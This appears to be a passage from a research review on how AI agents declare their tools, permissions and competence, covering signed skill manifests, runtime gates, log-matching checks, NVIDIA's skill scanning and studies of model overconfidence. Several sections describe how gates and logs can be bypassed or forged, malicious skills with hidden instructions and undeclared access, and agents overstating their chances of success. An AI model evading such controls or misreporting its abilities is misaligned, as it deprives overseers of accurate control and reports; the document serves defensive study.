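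Converting between formats can also change a claim. In an earlier version of the draft, Nederveld suggests that software should generate A2A cards from ADL files by turning the file's list of tools into the card's list of skills. An ADL file that lists `issue_refund` shows only that the agent can call that tool, but the converted card presents refunds as something the agent is likely to do well. The suggested mapping doesn't assign the agent's permissions to any field on the card, and two of the fields it maps to, `id` and `authentication`, don't exist in a version 1.0 card.

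### The refund manifest on two routes

A declaration can affect what an agent does when the runtime gives it to a model to read or when ordinary software acts on its fields. An agent card usually works both ways. Software goes down the card's list of interfaces and connects through the first one it supports, without needing a model. An orchestrator (an agent that assigns work to others) reads the card's skills to decide whether to delegate a task. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues describe how the orchestrator's software places the card's free text in the model's context. The text can then persuade or mislead the model like any other text.

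Suppose the shop pastes the refund manifest into the system prompt, and a customer asks for a $350 refund. The model has to work out that `max_without_approval` applies to this refund and that 350 exceeds it. It then has to interpret the instruction `ask_person`, but the manifest lists no tool with that name, and the only person in the conversation is the customer. A capable model will probably infer that a member of staff has to approve the refund, but the manifest is vaguer here than the prose version, which stated that requirement explicitly and included an instruction to wait. Even if the model interprets the manifest correctly, it may still call `issue_refund` without approval.

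On the other route, the runtime loads the manifest when it starts and consults it whenever the model requests a tool. A programmer might write the check like this:

```text
requested call: issue_refund, amount 350, currency USD

if the tool is not in permitted_actions      -> refuse
if the currency does not match the manifest  -> hold for staff
if the amount exceeds max_without_approval   -> hold for staff
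otherwise                                    -> run the call
```

The runtime holds the $350 refund no matter how the model understood its instructions. The programmer decided what `ask_person` means by writing code that puts the request in a staff queue. A different programmer could have written code that sends an email and lets the refund through. The manifest therefore blocks nothing by itself, and a runtime that never looks up the threshold will pay any amount even if the manifest is valid.

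A mistake in the file has different effects depending on whether a model or the software reads it. If somebody misspells the field as `max_without_aproval`, a model will probably still interpret it correctly. The software will find no threshold, and what it does next depends on how the programmer handled missing values. That is why it matters that ADL makes the runtime deny whatever the file doesn't grant.

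The shop can use both routes at once. The runtime can apply the $200 limit and also insert the same number into a sentence in the prompt, such as "For refunds above $200, request approval and tell the customer that staff will review it." The agent's instructions then match what the software will allow.

### Declarations generated from the running agent

A developer who maintains a description separately from the code has to remember to change both. In Ghumare's example of a small A2A agent, the developer types the skills into the card and writes the agent's program elsewhere. Nothing in that code checks that the card matches the program, so a shop could remove its agent's refund tool and continue to advertise refunds on the card.

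Generating the description from the agent's configuration avoids much of this drift. InstructorPHP, the programming library that writes parts of an agent's prompt, can also produce a separate self-description. Its example code assembles an agent, generates a description from the finished object and prints it as both readable text and JSON. Both versions come from the same object, so they should list the same tools. The example ends with an automatic check that a tool called `describe_self` appears in the list. A shop could write a similar check for `issue_refund` and run it before every release.

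ADL works in the opposite direction, with the runtime configuring the agent from the file. Either way, the developer only has to make a change in one place.

Generating a declaration from an agent's configuration keeps only some of its contents accurate. In the InstructorPHP example, the library copies a description of the agent's purpose that a developer wrote. If the refund agent starts to handle exchanges as well, the description will be out of date until someone rewrites it. The configuration also can't show whether the agent is good at judging damaged kettles, or whether the payment service is currently working.

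Automatic generation can introduce errors too. MCP's developers generate one version of their specification from another, and a wrong setting in that process restricted certain minimum, maximum and default values to whole numbers, although the original allowed decimals. Software that relied on the generated version could have rejected a maximum of 199.50. The July 2026 revision corrected the setting.

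A client's saved copy of a declaration can also go out of date. MCP now requires a server to specify how long a client may treat its list of tools as current. If the shop disconnects its voucher tool during that period, a client with a saved list may keep offering the tool to the model unless the server notifies it of the change. A shorter period reduces this problem but requires more frequent requests.

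### Does the format matter to the model?

A declaration's format could affect how a model responds to it, even if the facts stay the same. JSON attaches a name to every value, which might help a model find a limit in a long prompt. A prose sentence can connect the limit to its purpose and to the agent's next step. Both arguments are plausible, and it would take experiments to decide between them, but the experiments on prompts described above don't. Wilson and colleagues, Tallam and Chu all changed the content of a description, so their results can't show whether an agent would respect the same limit more often in JSON or in prose.

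The refund agent's two descriptions differ slightly in content, so comparing them as they stand would not be a fair test. A tester would have to give both versions the same facts, put them at the same place in the prompt and switch off the runtime's block on large refunds, which would otherwise hide the model's mistakes. The agent would then handle the same complaints under each version, with amounts just below and just above $200. The tester would count the large refunds it issued without asking and the small ones for which it asked unnecessarily. The tester should repeat the test on several models, because Hao and Ho found that the same training on self-descriptions moved some models in opposite directions.

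The result would help the shop decide what to put in the prompt. It would matter less to whether the shop keeps a structured file, because the runtime needs one to apply the limit even if the model follows prose better.

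## How can a declaration be verified?

A digital signature shows who signed a declaration and that nobody has changed it since, but not that it is true. NVIDIA's *Verify Signed Agent Skills*, a guide to the signatures on the company's skills, warns that "Signing does not prove a skill is safe." NVIDIA signs the whole skill directory because a skill often includes scripts and reference documents as well as the text file that the model reads. If somebody adds even one file after signing, a strict check fails.

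A test result applies only to the exact files the tester examined, and a signature lets a later user confirm that the installed files are the same.

### How often declarations and behaviour differ

Wu, Li and Liu (2026), in *Behavioral Integrity Verification for AI Agent Skills*, compared the declared and actual abilities of 49,943 skills from OpenClaw's public registry. They used a fixed list of 29 abilities, such as reading files or running commands. Ordinary software and a language model extracted one set of abilities from each skill's description and another from its code and instructions. If D is the declared set and A the actual one, a skill can go wrong in two ways:

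> undeclared abilities = A \ D
>
> unused declarations = D \ A

The backslash means "in the first set but not in the second". An undeclared ability is usually the more serious problem, because a skill that reads passwords without declaring it can do more harm than one that declares network access and never uses it.

At least 80% of the skills had a mismatch. Wu and colleagues attribute 81% of the mismatches they classified to oversight and 19% to malice, so a reviewer who looked only for attacks would miss most of them. These estimates come from an automated reading of the files, and nobody ran the skills to confirm them.

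In *SkillConsist* (Meng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), human reviewers found that 319 of 633 skills had declarations that didn't match their behaviour. The set included 133 packages from a benchmark of attacks, so the share among ordinary skills may be lower. The paper's automated checker found about 284 of the 319 inconsistent skills (89% recall) and wrongly flagged about 43 of the 314 consistent ones, so 87% of its flags were correct (its precision). A clean result from such a checker is useful evidence that a declaration is true, but not proof.

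### Five fields and seven checks

*Skills as Verifiable Artifacts* (Metere, 2026) proposes that the runtime treat every skill as untrusted code until somebody has verified it. Metere also develops enclawed, the open-source software behind the proposal, so the test results below come from the developer.

Each skill has a signed manifest with five required fields:

- A classification label, which states how sensitive the skill is and who may have it.
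- The side effects the skill may cause.
- The signer's identity.
- A version number that only increases, so that an attacker can't substitute an older signed manifest.
- A verification level.

Metere calls the side effects "capabilities", although the list also includes reading files, which changes nothing. The minimum vocabulary has nine entries:

| Entry | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `net.egress` | Contact a named host over the network |
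| `fs.read` | Read files under a given path |
| `fs.write.rev` | Write to a file in a way the runtime can undo |
| `fs.write.irrev` | Delete or overwrite a file permanently |
| `tool.invoke` | Call a named tool |
| `spawn.proc` | Start another program |
| `publish` | Post to an outside channel |
| `pay` | Transfer money or something similar |
| `mutate.schema` | Change the structure of a database or configuration |

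The `pay` entry takes a currency and an amount. Metere doesn't specify whether the amount is a maximum. If it is, the refund shop could declare `pay(USD, 200)`.

Before the agent reads any outside input, the runtime carries out seven steps and rejects the skill if any of them fails:

1. Read the manifest, rejecting unknown or missing fields.
2. Find the signer in the operator's list of trusted keys.
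3. Check the signature against the manifest and the skill's contents.
4. Confirm that the signer may sign skills with this classification.
5. Confirm that the person running the agent may use skills with this classification.
6. Confirm that the signer may vouch for the stated verification level.
7. Register the declared side effects and the level with the gate, the part of the runtime that decides whether a tool call may proceed.

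These steps confirm that the file is well formed and that the right people signed it. They don't run the skill or compare its scripts with its manifest, so any evidence that the declaration is true has to come from earlier work, which the verification level is meant to record.

### Four levels of verification

At the lowest level, **unverified**, nobody has vouched for the skill's behaviour. At **declared**, a trusted signer has examined the skill and attests that its side effects stay within the list. A **tested** skill has also passed a trial with agents that try to cause damage. A **formal** skill comes with a proof that a machine can check.

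The gate asks for approval only when an action is irreversible, meaning that the runtime can't undo it alone. A refund is irreversible because the runtime can't take the money back from the customer. Suppose the shop declares refunds of up to $200, and a member of staff handles approvals. The refund agent would need that person's approval as follows:

| Action | Unverified | Declared | Tested | Formal |
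|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look up an order | No | No | No | No |
| Save a draft reply that the runtime can delete | No | No | No | No |
| Refund $150 | Yes | No | No | No |
| Refund $350 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Send a gift voucher, which the manifest doesn't list | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The last two rows follow Metere's description of the gate. In another passage of the same paper, the gate refuses undeclared side effects, so it would block the $350 refund and the voucher without asking anyone.

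Approvals fall only when a skill reaches the declared level, which depends on the signer's judgement and reputation. Testing the skill doesn't reduce them further, but it makes the runtime stop the session if the log and the observed side effects disagree. The runtime treats a formal skill the same as a tested one. The shop would therefore have to decide whether one person's review is enough to let $150 refunds through, or whether to require a test first.

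Metere wants fewer approvals because people who have to approve every irreversible action start approving requests without reading them. The paper doesn't measure this effect.

The operator sets the level before the session starts, and the agent can't raise it. Metere prefers four fixed levels to a continuous trust score because an agent might argue its way to a slightly higher score. The agent also can't edit a loaded skill without approval, and an edited skill must be verified again before the next session.

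### Matching the log to what happened

To reach the tested level, a skill has to pass a one-to-one comparison in every round of the trial. Let W be the list of side effects that a tester observes, and L the list of actions that the log records as approved and successfully executed. Each entry consists of an operation and its target. The skill passes if

> W = L

with every entry appearing the same number of times on both sides.

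Suppose the refund agent's log contains one refund for order 1041 and one for order 1042. The payment company's records should show the same two refunds and no others. A third refund, for order 1043, would mean that something had bypassed the gate. A missing refund could mean that somebody forged a log entry or that a payment failed without an error. If the records showed both refunds going to order 1041, one would have reached the wrong target.

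The comparison doesn't check amounts. If an employee approved $150 for order 1041 and the payment tool sent $1,500, the operation and target would still match and the skill would pass. The comparison also misses an agent that reads private data and reveals it in a message, because no record changes. If someone else changes the same records during the session, the tester may not be able to tell which changes the agent made.

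A more basic limitation is that the manifest doesn't appear on either side of the equation. If the agent sent a voucher that the manifest didn't list, and the gate approved and logged it, W and L would still match. The test therefore shows mainly that the gate and the log work properly with this skill. It supports the declaration only indirectly, by showing that the skill caused no side effects that bypassed the gate.

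Metere tested the comparison in 27,000 runs with different numbers of files, agents and rounds. The comparison raised no false alarms in the 5,400 runs without a fault. In the other 21,600, the test software introduced a bypass, a forged entry, a silent failure or a wrong target, and the comparison caught every one. This is good evidence that the code works as designed, but these are the faults that the equation detects by definition.

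A second experiment used 9,724 messages written by models from ten families, about half of them intended as attacks. The open-source runtime stopped 76.3% of these without blocking any legitimate message, while an unprotected system stopped none. Metere attributes the misses to models that refused to write an attack or wrote one that didn't work, and reports that the runtime caught every attack containing a real fault. But that result excludes any message whose operation and target looked harmless, which could include attacks that hid their damage in the amount or content. The perfect score may therefore partly reflect how Metere defined a fault.

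Neither experiment tested whether the process can distinguish skills with true manifests from skills with false ones.

### Proving that a skill stays within its limits

The first paper presented the formal level only as a goal. A follow-up, *Methods for Formal Verification of Agent Skills* (Metere, 2026), sets out how to prove that an agent using a skill causes only the kinds of side effect that the skill declares. Software can analyse scripts because they are fixed programs, but a model is unpredictable, so the proof assumes that it might request anything.

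**Analysing the scripts.** Software works out every side effect that each script could cause, without running it. It replaces exact values with summaries, such as "any address ending in example.com" or "any amount from 0 to 200". If E is the set of side effects a script can really cause, Ê the analyser's estimate and D the declared set, the analysis has to establish that

> E ⊆ Ê ⊆ D

where ⊆ means "is contained in". The estimate may include effects that never happen, but it must not leave out any that can. If a script builds new code while it runs, the analyser can't predict the result and has to assume that anything is possible, so the skill fails.

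In Metere's example, a skill's manifest declares two side effects: fetching web pages from one domain and reading from a cache folder. The skill's script also writes to that folder. The analysis detects the undeclared write, and the operator can either add it to the manifest or change the script.

A developer can restrict an agent to its declared side effects by routing every tool call through a single function that accepts only those effects. A strict enough type system (the rules a programming language uses to reject invalid values) can prove that no call reaches a tool any other way. The model may still request an undeclared side effect, such as issuing a voucher, but the request won't reach the voucher tool.

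Software examines every possible sequence of tool calls up to a fixed length and looks for one in which something changes without a matching log entry. In longer sessions, the runtime checks changes against the log as they happen.

The first two methods together support the main conclusion. If no script can exceed D and no request outside D can reach a tool, then nothing the agent does through the runtime can exceed D. Metere states a stronger result that also covers requests the gate refuses, but this doesn't follow, because the proof doesn't rule out a model making such requests.

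The result also covers only the kind of each side effect, not details such as the amount paid. Refunds of $150 and $5,000 both count as `pay`, so the theorem as stated wouldn't show that refunds stay within the shop's $200 limit. The script analysis can track ranges of numbers, so a developer could extend the proof to cover amounts.

The proof depends on several assumptions:

- The runtime works correctly and records every action accurately.
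- The script analyser never misses a possible side effect.
- The runtime can intercept every tool call, with no route around the gate.

Even if all of these hold, the agent can still disclose private information in an ordinary message, and an attacker can still trick an employee into approving a harmful request.

Metere has built a simpler version than the theory requires. Its script analyser searches for known patterns of text in Python, shell and JavaScript code. A pattern search can miss a side effect that its author didn't anticipate, so it doesn't satisfy the second assumption. The search for exceptions tries every sequence of calls in turn, which quickly becomes impractical as the sequences get longer. With two declared side effects, and a third option for anything undeclared, there are 3⁸ = 6,561 sequences of eight calls but about 5 × 10⁴⁷ sequences of a hundred, the length in Metere's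 worked example. That example relies on more powerful tools, which developers can substitute for the built-in ones.

The software passes 53 unit tests, and Metere supplies one demonstration skill. These show that the parts run and that the software detects tampering with its evidence files, but not how well the system would handle a large collection of real skills.

Bhardwaj (2026), in *Formal Analysis and Supply Chain Security for Agentic AI Skills*, independently pursued a similar proof and tested the resulting software on 540 skills, half of them malicious. The software raised no false alarms, and the published scores imply that it detected 250 of the 270 malicious skills. Bhardwaj also reports that, on this benchmark, tracking how information moves through a skill caught nothing that a simple pattern search had missed.

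### What NVIDIA means by "verified"

NVIDIA publishes skills that teach agents to use its products. NVIDIA's *A Trust Pipeline for Agent Skills* describes an unchecked skill as "a set of statements" about what it does and how safe it is. The company's process replaces those statements with evidence that a reviewer can examine. NVIDIA now calls a skill verified if it has been catalogued, scanned, evaluated, signed and documented. The label did not require evaluation when NVIDIA introduced it in May 2026.

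NVIDIA's *Scan Agent Skills Before Installation* lists 68 patterns that its scanner looks for, including hidden instructions and undeclared access. A language model can also compare a skill's description with its code. A serious finding should block publication until the developers fix it or somebody formally accepts it, so a verified skill may still have a known risk that NVIDIA accepted.

NVIDIA's *Evaluate Agent Skills Before Publication* describes an evaluation that measures whether a skill helps by having an agent attempt the same tasks with and without it. The published report records the scores, the agents used and the date. A skill passes if it meets the standard with at least one supported agent, so a skill that works well in one runtime and poorly in another can still carry the label.

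NVIDIA published results for more than 300 skills in August 2026. On specialised tasks, the average score for correct answers rose from 46 out of 100 without the relevant skill to 87 with it. The gain across all measures ranged from about 2 to 46 points, depending on the product. But 85% of the skills had only one attempt per task, so the score for any single skill is uncertain. A skill's developers also normally supply the tasks, so they have some influence over the test's difficulty.

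If the refund shop followed NVIDIA's process, it would learn whether its refund skill contained known dangers, whether the skill helped the agent with a set of test complaints, and whether it had changed since it was signed. The shop wouldn't learn whether the agent could pay out $5,000. NVIDIA leaves such limits to separate runtime controls.

### Why competence claims go out of date

A limit on side effects can be proved because the proof relies on the scripts and the gate, and holds however the model behaves. It still holds if the shop replaces the model, as long as the scripts, manifest and runtime stay the same.

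Competence depends on what the model actually does with a particular complaint. No one can read from its weights how often it will recognise a broken kettle, so the shop has to test it. Suppose the agent decides 450 of 500 old complaints correctly, a success rate of 90%. A standard estimate of the 95% margin of error is

> 1.96 × √(0.9 × 0.1 / 500) ≈ 0.026

or about 2.6 percentage points either way. This margin covers only the luck of which complaints were in the sample. It doesn't allow for a new model, a change to the payment tool or a new style of fraudulent photo.

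A developer's published measurement of a skill's benefit can become wrong as the model is trained, even if the skill stays the same. *SkillDuet* (2026) trained a model for 150 steps on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, while keeping one group of skills unchanged. At each step, the model attempted the tasks with and without the skills. The skills raised its success rate by an average of 27 percentage points over the first 50 steps and 10 points over the next 50, but lowered it by 2 points over the last 50. *Before the Next Rollout* (2026) also found that the usefulness of unchanged skills shifts when training updates the model.

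The effect may be smaller when developers move to a newly released model. *Agent Skill Evolution* (2026) measured coding skills on 21 models and found that older and newer generations gained about the same amount from them. The results may differ because *SkillDuet* trained its model on the tasks the skills covered, so the model no longer needed the help. Even when the gain is stable, the old success rate is wrong for a new model that performs better both with and without the skill.

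Test results may also no longer hold after a change to the skill, the software it describes or the model that uses it. *Agent Skill Evolution* reports that most revisions to skills change a rule or procedure. *Repo2Skill-Evo* (2026) points out that most research evaluates skills against a fixed version of the software they describe, which leaves open whether they remain valid after an update. Anthropic's *Improving skill-creator* recommends rerunning tests when the model changes, since the same skill may behave differently.

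A useful competence claim therefore needs more than a percentage. For the refund agent, it should state the model, the versions of the skill and tools, the kind and number of complaints, and the date of the test. Software could then mark the claim as out of date when any of the listed versions changes. A change in the complaints would be harder for it to detect, so the shop should also repeat the test from time to time.

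### A self-model with a source for every entry

The self-aware agent that Yang proposes, known as SARSI, would extend this approach to everything an agent represents about itself. Its self-model has 11 parts, and each one has to come from a named source outside the model. The right-hand column below applies the scheme to the refund agent:

| Part | Required source | Possible entry for the refund agent |
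|---|---|---|
| Identity | Signed manifest and release registry | Refund agent, version 1.0.0 |
| Goals | Contracts set by the owner and governance services | Settle complaints under the shop's refund policy |
| Scope | Signed scope contract and routing policy | Refunds, but not exchanges |
| Competence | Hidden tests and verified past tasks | 450 of 500 test complaints decided correctly |
| Knowledge | Store of claims and where they came from | Payment confirmed by the order system; damage inferred from a photo |
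| Uncertainty | Calibration models and past outcomes | 80% likely to judge this photo correctly |
| Task state | Scheduler and task database | Waiting for staff to approve $350 |
| Authority | Policy engine, tool registry and credential service | May refund up to $200 without approval |
| Relationships | Owner's gateway and communication policy | Takes instructions from the shop, not from customers |
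| Development | Audit log, test reports and version history | Current model installed in October |
| Improvement | Improvement manager and release evidence | New photo instructions awaiting a test |

Before each task, software selects the relevant entries and puts them in the prompt with references to the evidence. For example, the refund agent wouldn't need its full version history to answer a customer's question about a kettle.

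Some of the sources would be simple to provide. The shop already needs a list of tools and a record of the $200 limit. Competence is harder, because Yang wants a separate estimate for each kind of task, updated only from verified outcomes. The simplest version uses a beta distribution, which represents uncertainty about a success rate with two numbers, α and β. The estimated rate is

> α / (α + β)

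Each verified success adds 1 to α and each failure adds 1 to β. If both start at 1, the estimate after 45 correct judgements and 5 wrong ones about photos of damaged goods would be 46 / 52, or about 88%. Yang would give less weight to outcomes from less similar tasks or less reliable evaluators.

The estimate also has to be retested or given less weight after an important change to the model or tools. One way to give it less weight would be to divide both numbers behind the estimate by ten. The estimated rate would stay at 88%, but its standard deviation, a measure of uncertainty, would grow from about 4 to 13 percentage points. New results would then change the estimate more quickly.

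The shop would still have to find out which judgements were correct. It could inspect the kettles customers return, but if it lets people keep broken goods, it may never learn which photos were fake. The self-model's competence estimate would then be based mostly on the easy cases.

Yang hasn't built or tested the design, but hypothesizes that its main benefit is better performance: agents with a sourced self-model should assign tasks better, estimate their chances more accurately and recover better from failures than agents that rely only on their current context. A test would have to separate the effect of having better information from the effect of checking it. If only the SARSI agent received its past success rates, it might do better just because it had more information. The comparison agent should therefore receive the same kinds of information in its prompt, without the outside services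 that keep the entries accurate.

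## Can an agent tell which tasks it will complete?

The refund shop's test results show how often its agent judges complaints correctly, but not whether it will get the next one right. If the agent could tell in advance, it could pass difficult complaints to staff and settle the rest itself. Researchers test this ability by asking an agent to estimate its chance of success on each task and comparing the estimates with the results.

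Suppose the refund agent gives these estimates for five complaints:

| Complaint | Estimated chance of a correct decision | Correct? |
|---|---|---|
| A | 90% | Yes |
| B | 80% | Yes |
| C | 80% | No |
| D | 70% | No |
| E | 60% | No |

Overconfidence is the predicted success rate minus the actual one. The agent's average predicted success rate here is 76% and it succeeds 40% of the time, so it is overconfident by 36 percentage points.

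Discriminatory power is the ability to give higher estimates to the tasks the agent will complete than to those it will fail. The usual measure is AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which equals the chance that a randomly chosen success has a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. The table contains six pairs of one success and one failure. A's estimate is higher than those of C, D and E, while B's is higher than those of D and E and ties with C's, so the AUROC is 5.5 / 6, or about 0.92. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect ranking 1.

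An agent can do well on one measure and badly on the other. If the shop subtracted 36 points from every estimate, the overconfidence would disappear and the AUROC would stay the same. An agent that answered 40% every time wouldn't be overconfident, but its estimates wouldn't help the shop decide which complaints to give to staff.

### Predictions before 1,140 coding tasks

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, ran three experiments on Llama, GPT and Claude models released between April 2024 and November 2025. In the first, each model read 1,140 Python tasks and estimated its chance of solving each one in a single attempt. The researchers warned in the prompt that failing a task later would be a very costly mistake. The model then attempted the tasks separately, and automatic tests checked its code.

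Every model was overconfident, although most were better than chance at ranking tasks by how likely they were to complete them. The more capable Claude models were less overconfident than the weaker ones and tended to rank tasks better, but most of them still ranked tasks worse than several Llama and GPT models did. The Llama and GPT families showed no improvement with capability.

Some newer models write out hidden reasoning before they answer. Barkan and colleagues switched this off because a model could otherwise solve the task first and then report how it went, so the results may not apply to these models in normal use.

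### Contracts that pay or cost a dollar

In the second experiment, a model received nine contracts one at a time, each for one programming task. It earned $1 for correct code and lost $1 for incorrect code. For each contract, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the code and learned the result. The full exchange stayed in the conversation for the next contract.

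The researchers drew on 271 tasks that every model had solved and 193 that every model had failed, with small adjustments for two models released later. They used all 2⁹ = 512 possible orders of solvable and unsolvable tasks, so half of the contracts were achievable. A model that accepted every contract or declined every contract would break even on average, and one with perfect foresight would earn $0.50 per contract.

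GPT-4.1 (April 2025) hardly changed its predictions over the nine contracts and made almost no profit. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting about half of the contracts by the fifth, and its profit rose. Other Claude Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 (February 2025) also earned much more with experience. Still, every model's average prediction stayed above 50%.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet earned more by becoming choosier about which contracts it accepted, although it got no better at ranking tasks by how likely it was to complete them. Suppose a model gains $1 for each contract it completes, loses $1 for each it fails, and would complete half of all the contracts offered. It would earn nothing by accepting them all. If it accepts only the half with its highest estimates and completes 70% of those, it earns 0.5 × (0.70 − 0.30) = $0.20 per contract offered.

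A poor decision can come from a bad estimate or from bad use of a good one. If p is the chance of success, the expected gain from accepting a contract is

> p × $1 − (1 − p) × $1 = (2p − 1) dollars

so a model that cares only about average profit should accept whenever p exceeds 50%. Barkan and colleagues found that most decisions followed a threshold of this kind, but a higher one. They interpret this as risk aversion. If u(w) is the value a model attaches to a total profit of w dollars, a threshold of p implies that

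> p × [u(w + 1) − u(w)] = (1 − p) × [u(w) − u(w − 1)]

With a threshold of 75%, for example, losing a dollar matters three times as much as gaining one. A high threshold also explains how a small change in confidence can have a large effect. If a model's estimates fall from 80% to 70%, it starts declining those contracts.

Barkan and colleagues conclude that the models' decisions were roughly rational given their estimates, but poor because those estimates were too high. The overestimates are well documented, but the evidence of rationality is weaker. A model that accepted every contract would automatically fit a threshold rule. The researchers also checked that each model's u rises with profit, but any threshold between 0% and 100% guarantees that. The models also wrote the estimate and the decision in the same reply, so the two might agree only because models tend to continue a text consistently.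 The apparent risk aversion may come from the prompt, which told the models to decline any contract they weren't confident of completing.

### Confidence during and after the work

In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models from 2024 and 2025 worked on 499 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software bugs. After each tool call, the agent estimated its chance of fixing the bug. The estimates mostly didn't improve as the agent learned about the task, though Barkan and colleagues had expected them to. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o (May 2024) became much less overconfident. Four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking tasks by their chance of success after submitting their work than after the first step. Models that used hidden reasoning did no better than those that didn't.

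*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studied newer models on 100 harder repairs from SWE-bench Pro. One agent wrote each repair, and separate agents running on the same model estimated whether it would work. Some made their estimate before the work began, seeing only the task and the existing code. Others reviewed the finished repair, and a third group was told to search it for bugs before estimating.

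| Model | Released | Actual success | Predicted before the work | Predicted on review | Predicted after a search for bugs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 35% | 70% | 73% | 61% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | November 2025 | 22% | 99% | 77% | 62% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 27% | 64% | 61% | 47% |

Barkan's contract can illustrate what such errors could cost, although Kaddour and colleagues offered no payments. Suppose each submitted repair earned $1 if it worked and cost $1 if it didn't. Gemini 3 Pro would gain an average of 0.77 − 0.23 = $0.54 per repair at a 77% success rate, but lose 0.78 − 0.22 = $0.56 at its actual rate of 22%.

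Seeing the finished repair didn't help the reviewers tell good work from bad. Their AUROC was between 0.51 and 0.58, slightly below the 0.53 to 0.64 of the agents that predicted beforehand, although the differences could be due to chance. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible repair reassures the reviewer and distracts from the difficulty of the task.

These results matter for any rule that makes an agent ask for help when its confidence is low, such as the one in the Intent Description Language. In the ordinary reviews, 72% of the estimates for failed repairs were 70% or higher, so a rule to call a person only below 70% would have missed those failures. Searching for bugs reduced that share to 45%.

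In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line repair that added a missing field an 85% chance of working. The bug-finding reviewer gave it 25% after noticing that another part of the program would still leave the field out, and the repair failed. But for GPT-5.2-Codex, searching for bugs lowered estimates by about the same amount for good and bad repairs. Simple recalibration, which uses past results to convert stated probabilities into realistic ones, corrected that model's overconfidence far better. But it couldn't improve the ranking of repairs, so most of the corrected estimates must have been close to the 35% average. For Gemini and Claude, searching for bugs lowered estimates more on failed repairs, but 100 tasks were too few to rule out chance.

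Kaddour and colleagues also asked agents to assess work in progress. Claude's average estimate of the chance of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three-quarters, which was below its actual success rate. The estimates fell about as much for repairs that later worked as for those that failed. Barkan and colleagues had found the opposite trend in Claude Sonnet models. One possible reason is that Barkan and colleagues questioned the agent doing the work, while Kaddour and colleagues asked a separate agent to look for problems such as signs of confusion.

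### Tests of models from 2026

More recent models are still overconfident. *Blind Spots* (Suvarna, Desai and Elgohary, 2026) tested three models from 2026 on computer tasks done by typing commands, such as configuring a server. Each model read only the task description and estimated its chance of success five times, and the researchers averaged the estimates. They measured actual success over up to 32 attempts per task. The predicted rates below are approximate because they come from adding the published gap to the success rate.

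| Model | Benchmark | Predicted | Actual | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | TBLite | 86% | 73% | 13 |
| Tmax-9B | TBLite | 77% | 55% | 22 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | TBLite | 80% | 42% | 38 |
| GLM-5.2 | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 77% | 62% | 15 |
| Tmax-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 56% | 32% | 24 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 63% | 22% | 41 |

GLM-5.2 is a large model with publicly available weights, and the other two are small enough to run on a consumer's device. On TBLite, the three models' predictions differed by 9 points, while their success rates differed by 31, so GLM-5.2 had the smallest gap between predicted and actual success mainly because it completed more tasks. All three lowered their predictions on the harder benchmark, but the predictions were still too high.

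*Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026) studied ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra, the newest model in these tests, in August 2026. The researchers asked the model to list 100 open conjectures in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it had at least a 50% chance of resolving. They removed problems that were unclear or already solved, which left 87. The model predicted an average success rate of 61.7% but resolved nine of the 87, or 10.3%.

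The model resolved nine of the 87 open conjectures, but its estimates of its chances of success were very poor as probabilities. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between the estimate and the result (1 for success and 0 for failure), was 0.351. Lower is better, and answering 50% every time would have scored 0.25. The estimates were more useful for ranking the conjectures, with an AUROC of 0.714. The model resolved 4 of the 17 conjectures to which it gave at least a 75% chance, compared with 5 of the other 70.

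The model probably widened the gap by choosing problems that looked solvable. Such a list will include many whose difficulty it underestimated, so its estimates for an ordinary list might be less inflated. The AUROC is also uncertain because it depends on nine successes, some of which shared a method of proof.

Models predict their own success better on short questions. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) tested 15 models on 200 multiple-choice questions, and two had better Brier scores than a human tester. Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) had the best score, 0.103. Newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Estimating the chance that one answer is correct is easier than predicting the outcome of a long task with many steps.

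### Difficulty or self-knowledge?

A high AUROC may only show that an agent can recognise a difficult task. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) separates this ability from telling which attempts at the same task will fail, using simulated household tasks. An agent running on Qwen2.5-7B (September 2024) had an AUROC of 0.88 across different tasks, but 0.65 between successful and failed attempts at the same task. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so a rule that used only the number of steps, lowering its confidence at each one, scored 0.75.

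Moran and Whiting (2026), in *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, asked 20 models released between March 2024 and February 2026 whether they could answer questions in fields such as law, mathematics and scientific programming. When one model said yes to a question and another said no, the one that said yes was hardly more likely to succeed, after adjusting for one model being better overall. The models largely agreed on which factual questions were hard and differed mainly in how readily they said yes.

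In one example from *Blind Spots*, Qwen3.5-9B and GLM-5.2 both predicted an 88% chance of success on a task involving login tokens. GLM-5.2 succeeded in 26 of 32 attempts and Qwen3.5-9B in none. But on another task, Qwen3.5-9B predicted 18% and succeeded once in 32 attempts, while GLM-5.2 predicted 96% and succeeded 29 times. Moran and Whiting's result is therefore a general tendency. They also tested single answers rather than the work of agents.

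The refund shop can use estimates that reflect only difficulty. If the agent recognises that a blurred photo is hard for any model to judge, it can still send the complaint to staff. But the shop could not rely on these estimates to choose between two agents by giving each complaint to the more confident one.

### Does a list of skills help an agent decline?

An agent should be able to decline a task more easily when it lacks access to a necessary tool, because it can compare the request with a list of its tools.

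*Contract-Grounded Behavior Tree Synthesis via Coding Agent* (Salfity, Anderson and Pryor, 2026) tested this with robots. An agent retrieved a machine-readable list of the robot's skills, such as moving to a place or detecting an object, and combined them into a plan. Software rejected any plan that used an unlisted skill or invalid values. Most of the experiment used tasks the robot could do, but ten requests needed skills that weren't on the list, such as speaking or counting objects.

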